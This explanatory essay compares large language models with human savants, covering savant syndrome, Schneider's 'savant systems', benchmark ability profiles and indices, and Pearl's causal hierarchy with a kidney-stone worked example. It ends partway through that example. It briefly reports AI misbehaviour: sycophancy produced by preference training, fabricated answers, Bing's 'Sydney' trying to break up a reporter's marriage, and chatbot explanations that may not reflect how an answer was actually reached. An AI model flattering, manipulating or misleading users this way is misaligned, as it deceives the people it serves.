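# Savant-like AI systems: superhuman calculation and memory with weak causal reasoning and weak theories

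## What "savant-like" means in people and in machines

A savant-like AI system far exceeds people at some tasks and performs clearly below ordinary adults at others. People often suspect that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, excel at calculation and recall but do badly at working out causes and building a theory of a whole domain. The word "savant" comes from psychology, where it describes people with both a disability and an extraordinary skill.

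The neurologist Oliver Sacks described one such case, the twins John and Michael. As *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* retells his account, the twins were twenty-six and had IQs of sixty. They were remarkable at working out calendar dates and could break numbers into their prime factors. Yet they could not add or subtract accurately, and they did not understand what multiplication means. Sacks's account is a clinical history, not an experiment, so the details deserve some caution, but many other people show the same general pattern.

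### Savant syndrome

Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, define savant syndrome as remarkable talent in one or more areas together with a developmental condition, most often autism. The skills are usually in art, music, mathematics, calendar calculation or memory for facts. An ordinary savant's skill is remarkable only relative to the person's own general ability, while a "prodigious" savant's skill exceeds what the general population can do. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, for example, draws highly detailed cityscapes from memory. Prodigious savants are the relevant comparison for a machine with superhuman skills.

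Estimates of how common the syndrome is among autistic people vary from 10 to 30 per cent in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* to a figure of up to 37 per cent cited by Hughes and colleagues. Much of the variation presumably reflects how exceptional a skill must be for each researcher to count it. Researchers have also used the name for different groups of people. Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* puts most savants' IQs between 40 and 70, whereas Hughes and colleagues recruited high-functioning adults who reported their own skills.

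Calendar calculation, the ability to name the weekday of a given date, is among the most characteristic savant skills, yet it may need little arithmetic. An ordinary year has 365 days, which is 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two when a 29 February falls in between. The first of March was a Friday in 2013, a Saturday in 2014, a Sunday in 2015 and a Tuesday in 2016. Over 28 years the shifts add up to 28 + 7 = 35 days, or exactly five weeks, so the pattern repeats unless the period includes a century year without a leap day, such as 2100. The full calendar repeats every 400 years, which is 146,097 days, or exactly 20,871 weeks. Anyone who has learned these patterns can work out the weekdays of many other dates from a few memorised ones.

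Psychologists have not settled how savants work out the day of the week for a given date. Jarrett (2009), in *Calendar calculating savants with autism*, finds it implausible that they use one of the published algorithms, because they often struggle with mathematics. The savants he describes could not explain their method. Another savant, known as FC, explained that he thinks of the days as musical notes, with C for Monday and B for Sunday. In the tests that *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* reports, FC made one mistake in ten past dates and one in ten future dates.

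Memory plays a part in calendar calculation. Heavey (1997) studied ten calendar calculators and found a highly efficient memory specific to their talent. But some savants can also name the years in which a date falls on a given weekday, which a store of memorised dates would not easily allow. Tes' *It will happen 32nd month* describes a professor who matched the best savants on dates as distant as the year 820,000 but struggled to name years in which 1 March falls on a Wednesday. The more able savants listed such years in order. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* treats this ability to work in both directions as evidence that savants grasp the laws of the calendar, having inferred them from a limited number of examples.

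If that is right, the popular picture of the savant as someone who recalls without understanding is wrong, or at least too simple. Good calendar calculators seem to have something like a compact theory of one very small domain, even when they cannot put it into words. The skill also does not require a disability. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* notes that the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway both had it.

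The label has a bad history. In 1887 the British doctor J. Langdon Down described ten people as "idiot savants", and "savant syndrome" later replaced that insult. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why a significant part of the autistic community still finds the concept deeply problematic. Stereotypes have long conflated autism with savant ability, although many autistic people have no such skill, some highly intelligent autistic people have no marked cognitive deficit, and some savants are not autistic. The concept also treats a talent as half of a medical condition, although the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, does not recognise savant syndrome as a diagnosis. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Joseph Straus, who would rather treat such abilities as part of normal human variation, the product of particular skills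 and interests. Applied to machines, the word can describe uneven performance without implying anything about autistic people.

### Schneider's savant systems

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) defines a savant as any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold both qualify. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word more specifically. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) argues that people and AI services are joining into planet-wide networks that process information and may develop goals. She starts from the premise that "hyperintelligent" AI exists or will exist, and introduces several terms to defend it.

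Her umbrella class, hyperintelligence, includes both superintelligence, meaning AI that outsmarts people in every way, and savant systems, which combine extreme capabilities with significant deficits. She distinguishes both from "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence), her term for AI that behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks. This distinction lets her question the common assumption that AI must pass through a humanlike stage before it can become anything greater.

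She begins her case that savant systems already exist by claiming that chatbots are general intelligences, because they integrate material across topics and kinds of input, such as text and images, and respond flexibly to new situations. She then points to abilities that no person has. A chatbot can produce ten definitions of a term in an instant or a ten-page paper in seconds, and it can draw on much of the internet to answer a question. Finally, she lists deficits that normal adults do not usually show. Language models hallucinate, or fabricate answers. They are sycophantic, echoing the user's views. They reproduce biases in their training data, and they sometimes behave erratically, as when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, tried to break up a reporter's marriage. She concludes that a system with these abilities and deficits is a savant system, and that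 hyperintelligence therefore already exists, since savant systems count as hyperintelligent.

Schneider's argument is valid, but she counts savant systems as hyperintelligent, which sets the standard low enough for a flawed chatbot to meet. Her evidence is also dated. The Sydney episode took place in February 2023, and she grants that erratic behaviour has become less frequent since. More importantly for the savant comparison, the four deficits are mostly failures of reliability and conduct. A model that flatters its user may be able to produce the right answer. Unlike the twins' failure at addition, none of the four is a low score on a separate mental ability.

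That list does not include weak causal reasoning or weak theories of a domain. Other authors made that diagnosis, so citing Schneider for it is a mistake. She supplies the category and the claim that current language models belong in it.

### Chess programs, superintelligence and "strange intelligence"

A savant system has a wider range of abilities than a chess program. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess better than any person but could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain Schneider's term as covering systems with at least one ability above the strict-AGI standard and some below it. That description alone would include Deep Blue, but they also state that savant systems are more general than the standard examples of narrow AI, which excludes it. A chatbot that writes legal arguments, translates poetry and debugs software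 is general enough to qualify.

A savant system differs from a superintelligence in how weak it is in its worst domains. The usual definition of superintelligence, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires performance far above people in "virtually all" domains, so it allows some exceptions. A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* shows a hypothetical superintelligence that surpasses people in all but three of twenty domains. If one of those three were causal reasoning, and the system were worse at it than ordinary adults, some people would call it a superintelligence with a blind spot and others would call it an exceptionally broad savant, because the definitions do not settle such a case.

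| Kind of system | Range | Strongest abilities | Weakest abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | One domain | Above the best people | Absent outside chess |
| Savant-like system | Many domains | Far above people | Clearly below ordinary adults |
| Strict AGI | Many domains | At the normal human level | At the normal human level |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all domains | Far above people | Few or no significant deficits |

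A system can be generally intelligent in the looser sense and still belong in the savant row. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that today's systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Schneider could agree, since she too calls chatbots general intelligences and denies only that they match the human pattern.

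Like her, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, one formula might rank a chatbot above a person and an equally plausible one might rank it below. They therefore recommend comparing systems by their similarity to us. "Familiar intelligence" works as ours does, in its behaviour or its mechanisms. "Strange intelligence", the term they introduce for AI, mixes superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that people do not show, and the mixture can occur within one domain as well as between domains. A strange system might offer a superhuman insight into a problem and then make an error that hardly any person would make.

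Their argument is philosophical and presents no new measurements, but it limits what we can conclude from calling a system savant-like. Without a common scale, there may be no fact about whether such a system is more or less intelligent than a person overall. The label is still usable because it requires only comparing the system with people on calculation and causal reasoning separately.

"Jagged intelligence" is a more popular name for much the same unevenness. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts AI systems' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a study by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to primary-school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but all the models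 tested did substantially worse on problems with remarks of this kind. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ability profile has to belong to a single system, and the systems that won medals were not necessarily the models that did worse in Apple's tests. The Apple result, which the essay dates to 2025, also concerns models that newer ones have since replaced.

### The diagnosis: weak on causes, weak on theories

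*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest statement of the two deficits suspected in savant-like AI, a lack of causal models and a lack of theories, though it predates today's chatbots. It contrasts two views of intelligence. In the first, intelligence recognises statistical patterns and uses them to predict. In the second, it builds models of the world and uses them to explain what happened, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. Lake and colleagues hold that human thought works the second way. Infants already track objects and expect them to persist, and they understand that other people have goals. Lake and colleagues regard this early physics and psychology as causal models, and they think later learning consists mainly of extending these models and building "causally structured theories of other domains".

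However, they were criticizing the neural networks of the time, which labelled photographs and played Atari games. They also expected future networks to look very different, perhaps with causal reasoning built in or learned. So the paper describes what a system would need to think as people do, but it is not evidence about any system now in use.

*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl as saying that deep learning has "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". In his view, such systems learn associations, for example that customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy another product, but cannot work out what an action would cause or what would have happened under different circumstances. The Yale Review gives a medical example. A network trained on photographs of skin lesions became very accurate at telling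 malignant from benign ones, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Rulers appeared often in the images of malignant lesions, so the association was real, but it didn't help explain what makes a lesion dangerous.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) applies the point to language models. It argues that text is a passive record, so a model trained on it learns which things tend to occur together but not what happens when someone intervenes to change one of them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the training data include millions of descriptions of interventions, from recipes to clinical trials, even though the model has performed none of them. The paper concedes that its proposed alternative, a model that predicts the effects of actions, may also learn spurious correlations if its training data come only from observation.

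*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) poses a more direct challenge. Language models can already give plausible causal explanations and reason about what people intend, tasks that many psychologists thought required structured models of the world. Their reasoning often lacks the abstraction that such world models should provide, but so does some everyday human reasoning. To be fair, a machine should therefore be judged against the scores of actual people on the same questions, not against an idealised reasoner, since most people would also look deficient by that standard.

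### How training could produce such a profile

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text with the next word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (in practice, the units are often fragments of words). A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Training reduces the sum of −log P(next word | preceding words) over an enormous body of text. In The Yale Review's example, a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade breaks off after "than he", and the network should assign a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes".

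This objective rewards whatever improves prediction, with no explicit requirement for a causal model or a theory. People disagree about what networks learn as a result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that to predict text well, a network must learn a model of the world that produced it. He has also said that these models generalise "dramatically worse than people", so he evidently thinks that any model of the world they learn can't do everything ours can.

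Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Human workers compare several responses to the same request and pick the best, and developers train the model to produce responses more like the workers' choices. Sycophancy comes partly from this training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Reasoning models go through another stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as solving an equation with a known solution or writing code that must pass a set of tests, and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes the sequences of steps that led to success more probable and the others less so. Over many rounds, the model learns to write out long intermediate work, try alternatives and correct slips before answering. The underlying design stays the same. According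 to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a reasoning model still produces one piece of text after another in the same loop.

This stage may explain why models are especially strong in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check exactly. Historical explanations and new theories are harder to grade automatically, so models may not face the same training pressure there. Reasoning models need not fail at causal reasoning, though, because developers can write causal problems with known solutions, or let a model act in a simulated world and score what happens.

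### Where the comparison with people fails

A human savant usually has one or a few exceptional skills, and the memory that goes with them tends to be limited to the same areas. A language model is strong in many subjects that have little in common, such as law, programming and translation. Their deficits also differ, since some savants have great difficulty with ordinary conversation, which is among the things chatbots do best.

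Savant skills mostly appear in early childhood. One theory of their origin is that reduced interest in the social world frees time and attention for a talent. Another points to an obsessive urge to practise. Consistent with this, when Hughes and colleagues compared 44 autistic savants with 36 other autistic adults and 31 controls, the savants reported more obsessional behaviour, as well as greater sensory sensitivity and a stronger drive to find rules. A language model has no childhood and no interests that could crowd out others. It acquires its skills together, as a program adjusts its weights, and its store of knowledge is then frozen, according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. It can use new material that a user supplies in a conversation, but this does not change the weights.

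The savants did not explain their methods, but a chatbot asked how it reached an answer will usually offer an explanation. The explanation may justify the answer well, but *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* distinguishes such a justification from a record of the process that produced the answer. Unlike the savants' silence, a chatbot's fluent account of causes could mislead an examiner into thinking that the model used that account to reach its answer.

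The theory of freed attention suggests that a savant's weakness contributes to the exceptional ability. In language models, strong recall does not obviously depend on weak causal reasoning, since larger networks and more training text have tended to improve many abilities together. If tests find a deficit in causal reasoning, developers may be able to reduce it without losing the model's strengths.

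## Measuring how uneven a system's abilities are

An examiner can check whether a system is savant-like by using an ability profile, which compares the system's score on each ability with a human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one.

### Building an ability profile

The examiner first lists the abilities to measure. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind use ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Causal reasoning and theory-building are not listed separately, so an examiner who suspects deficits there should add them. Otherwise, strong deduction could hide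 weak causal inference within a single reasoning score.

Each ability then needs several tasks that isolate it and vary in format and difficulty. The tasks should stay secret, because a system that has seen the answers may be recalling them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

To compare a system with people, both must do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a sensible group for judging weaknesses, since even an ordinary adult would seem to have deficits when compared with experts. But even with a better sample, the comparison is limited because, as The Yale Review points out, tests designed for people assume that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. A high mark in a bar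 exam may therefore predict something about a law graduate that it does not predict about a chatbot.

Deciding whether to include tools in the test is harder. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. For the savant comparison, it makes sense to test the system both with and without tools, since a chatbot that sends its sums to a calculator program may have no unusual ability at arithmetic itself.

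Burnell and colleagues score the system on each ability by the percentage of the human sample it outperforms. They count a score below the human median on even one ability as a significant weakness. That threshold is too lenient for identifying a savant-like system, because half the human sample also falls below the median. A system should count as "clearly below ordinary adults" on an ability only if it scores below most of them by more than the measurement error.

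The part of that error due to the limited number of questions is easy to calculate. A system that answers 20 of 50 questions correctly scores 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 26 to 54. If the human median is 50, the result does not establish a deficit. With 200 correct answers out of 500, the interval narrows to about 36 to 44, and the deficit is much more credible. Asking more questions does not fix poor prompts or tasks that measure the wrong ability, the other two sources of uncertainty that Burnell and colleagues identify.

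### How the choice of index changes the verdict

Suppose an examiner tests a system on five abilities and sets the typical adult's score on each at 100. The system scores 400 for calculation, 300 for recall, 100 for reading, 40 for causal reasoning and 20 for theory-building. Whether it counts as superhuman overall depends on how the examiner combines the five scores.

| Method | Overall score | Compared with a person at 100 |
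|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 172 | Far above |
| Geometric mean | 99 | About equal |
| Harmonic mean | 55 | Well below |
| Minimum | 20 | Far below |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by five, so a surplus in calculation can make up for almost any deficit elsewhere. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root. As multiples of the human score, the product is 4 × 3 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.96, and its fifth root is about 0.99. Here a score at one-fifth of the human level cancels out a score at five times that level. All four methods belong to one family, the generalised means:

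M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Lowering p gives weak scores more weight. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞.

The average also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If causal reasoning and theory-building each receive 40 per cent of the weight and the other three abilities share the rest equally, the arithmetic mean drops from 172 to 77. The unit of measurement matters too. On a percentile scale, nobody can score above 100, so the peaks in calculation and recall shrink. If the system beats everyone at those two, half the sample at reading, 5 per cent at causal reasoning and 1 per cent at theory-building, its mean percentile is about 51, which makes it look like an average adult.

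The example illustrates why Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to ranking intelligence on a single scale, because equally plausible formulas place the same system above, level with or below a person. For the same reason, they also object to sceptics who dismiss a system over one bizarre mistake and to enthusiasts who infer broad ability from an IQ test.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument still allows some rankings. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability, any formula that rewards higher scores will rank it at least as high. The choice of formula affects the order only when each system is better at something. They also say that a linear scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. If the correlations are strong, most reasonable formulas should agree.

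### Why one number can summarise many benchmarks

Language models' rankings on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

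The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this regularity to place models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent.

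Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the prediction, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then found the other values that best fit all the known scores together. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share a benchmark with each of them. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, which implies WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent.

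According to Epoch AI, the public version of the index now combines 41 benchmarks and scores models on a larger scale. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, and its interval overlaps so much with Claude Fable 5's that the index can't reliably separate them.

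Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not capture everything a model can do, but they chose it for simplicity and it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81 per cent of the variation on average. Its errors also follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

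Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation, to look for such patterns. The first component accounts for about half the variance. The benchmarks that dominate it all have positive weights, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The second component gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which explains the title. This second component was only borderline significant, so most of the variance left after the first could be noise.

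Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago and explained it with a "general factor", a single underlying variable that would make someone good at many tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one in language models, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in 2023, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests, because factor analysis can only find distinctions that the tests reveal. The general factor also need not be a mental faculty, since larger training runs could raise many separate abilities at once. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites Ilić and Gignac for a strong correlation between capabilities and the computation used in training.

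Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used the regularity to make predictions in their 2024 work on "observational scaling laws". Ordinary scaling laws come from training a series of increasingly large models and plotting how performance improves. Ruan and his co-authors instead take the benchmark scores of existing models, reduce them to a few measures of capability, and relate those measures to training computation and to performance on other tasks. Ho and colleagues make no assumption about computation, but they also find a low-dimensional summary useful.

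### What the correlations leave out

Two abilities can correlate strongly across models even when each model is much better at one than the other. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on calculation and 5, 10 and 15 on causal reasoning. The scores correlate perfectly because every 30-point rise in calculation comes with a 5-point rise in causal reasoning, but the gap between the two abilities grows from 15 points to 65. If ordinary adults score 60 on both tests, the third model is above them at calculation and far below them at causal reasoning, which the correlation doesn't show.

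A correlation between benchmark scores compares models only with one another. If the correlation is strong and positive, a model that leads on one benchmark will probably do well on the other, relative to other models. Judging whether a model is savant-like requires knowing how people would score on each benchmark, which the correlation doesn't show.

A single capability score can order models quite well and still fail when people are added to the comparison. In the formula behind the Epoch index, if the slopes are positive, the predicted score on every benchmark rises with capability, so a more capable test-taker should score higher on all of them. The formula therefore cannot place GPT-5 above a person on one test and below the same person on another, which is roughly the pattern GPT-5 shows. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that language models broadly match or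 exceed most well-educated people at reading, writing and mathematics. Yet on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent against a human average of 88.9.

Even the correlations between models may be somewhat inflated. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates tends to raise them, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Models from the past year may rank differently on different benchmarks.

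The cause of the correlations is also disputed. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both predict roughly the same benchmark scores, but they differ on abilities that nobody has tried to improve. Causal reasoning should improve along with everything else if the deep explanation is right, but if the contingent one is right, it may lag until someone works on it, even as the overall index climbs.

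Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic focused on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further effort. A better test would check whether scores on a benchmark for some unusual ability that developers had not trained for follow the general trend. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual for it.

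### Peaks and gaps in recent models

Mathematics is one of the clearest peaks in AI ability. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a benchmark that runs from undergraduate to research mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) put the best score at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 at about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. An ordinary adult would be unlikely to solve any of them, so this score is superhuman compared with the general population. It does not show how much harder the problems could become before the model failed, because the model already solves nearly all of them.

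METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later revised the values for recent models down by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

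These horizons are consistent with a general trend. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's horizon from its estimated capability, C_m, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Their equation, horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58), gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's measurements.

A model with a horizon of several hours may still be unreliable on shorter tasks. If success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, a model's 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50 per cent horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80 per cent horizon, so reaching the second means halving the task length twice. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. The wider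 this gap, the more often the model will fail at tasks much shorter than the longest ones it can finish. A model may fail a long task because of poor memory, poor planning or a mistaken belief about causes, and neither horizon shows which ability is missing.

The most detailed published profile of separate abilities is by Hendrycks and colleagues. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten equally weighted domains. The domains are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which organises human mental abilities by how scores on many tests vary together. The scores below are percentages of the maximum in each domain.

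| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in every row, so the choice of formula cannot reverse their order. Neither model beats the well-educated adult in every row, and because scores are capped at 100, the profile doesn't record how far a model exceeds that standard. It therefore shows gaps much better than it shows savant-like peaks. For example, the score of 30 for speed hides large differences between tasks. Khoja, who helped write the framework, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as much faster than people at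 reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks involving sound, images or using a computer.

The memory scores complicate the comparison with human savants. GPT-5 learned many facts in training, but it scores zero for storing new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues regard keeping a long document available during a conversation as a workaround that fails over days or weeks. GPT-5 also retrieves facts unreliably. Khoja and Hiscott report that it made up answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of highly specific factual questions. "Superhuman memory" accurately describes how much a model can recall, but not how reliably it recalls facts or how well it learns new ones.

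The profile gives little direct evidence of weak causal reasoning or weak theories, the two deficits that people most often suspect. It has no domain for causal reasoning, and one of its few plainly causal questions, about what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, falls under general knowledge. All the points GPT-5 lost for on-the-spot reasoning were in two areas related to building theories. It earned half marks for induction, or finding the rule behind a set of examples, and none for adaptation, or working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. Poor vision may partly explain these losses. On Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns, Khoja and Hiscott found that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were presented as text.

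Equal weighting has also drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage would gain nine points towards its AGI score from speed alone. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals with the generalised means. GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58, one point above the published total, while its geometric mean was 16 and its harmonic mean was 0.

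GPT-5's score of 16 depends on how zeros are handled. A true geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero, so Fourati substituted a tiny positive number. Substituting 1 per cent instead would raise the result to about 39. He prefers to average over the whole range from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. As support, he cites its scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But a puzzle score and an average across ten domains measure different things, so their closeness may be a coincidence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves advise reporting the full profile because a total can hide a critical failure.

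In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models may have closed some of GPT-5's gaps, so an examiner can't combine those gaps with GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score into one system's profile.

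## Testing causal reasoning

The profile that Hendrycks and colleagues published has no domain for causal reasoning, so an examiner who suspects a deficit there needs other tests. Most of these rely on Judea Pearl's classification, which sorts causal questions by the kind of information needed to answer them.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. Questions about association concern what we can learn about one thing by observing another, such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. The answer is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we observe x.

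A question about an intervention is about what would happen if someone acted. For example, a shop may want to know how much it would sell if it doubled its price. Its old sales records may be misleading, because past price rises may have coincided with shortages that also affected sales. The answer is P(y | do(x)), the probability of sales y given do(x), which means setting the price X to x from outside.

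A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. For example, someone whose headache has gone may wonder whether it would have gone without the aspirin. Pearl writes the answer as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Anyone who can answer all the questions at this level can also answer those at the other two, but the reverse does not hold.

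A structural causal model gives an exact meaning to questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four parts: background variables that the model does not explain, variables that it does explain, a function that sets the value of each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Running the functions produces the data that an observer would see. To represent an intervention on X, one replaces the function for X with a chosen value and leaves the other functions unchanged. To answer a counterfactual question, one first uses what actually happened to work out the likely values of the background variables, then makes the change and runs the functions again.

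Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented drug that helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. As a result, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated ones. But if everyone had to take the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. At the counterfactual level, about 89 per cent of the untreated patients who survived would have died had they taken the drug, which shows that the doctors chose their patients well.

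### The kidney-stone data

The same reversal can occur in real medical records. A well-known 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments gave these cure rates.

| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large kidney stones, but B did better overall. This happened because doctors used A more often for large stones, which are harder to treat. Large stones made up 75 per cent of A's cases and 23 per cent of B's.

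The raw cure rate for a treatment t averages over the stone sizes z that its own patients happened to have:

P(cure | t) = Σ_z P(cure | t, z) × P(z | t)

To find out what would happen if every patient received the same treatment, the average should use the sizes found among all 700 patients. Pearl gives the formula:

P(cure | do(t)) = Σ_z P(cure | t, z) × P(z)

Small stones accounted for 357 of the 700 cases, or 51 per cent, and large stones for the other 49 per cent. The calculation is therefore:

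P(cure | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83

P(cure | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

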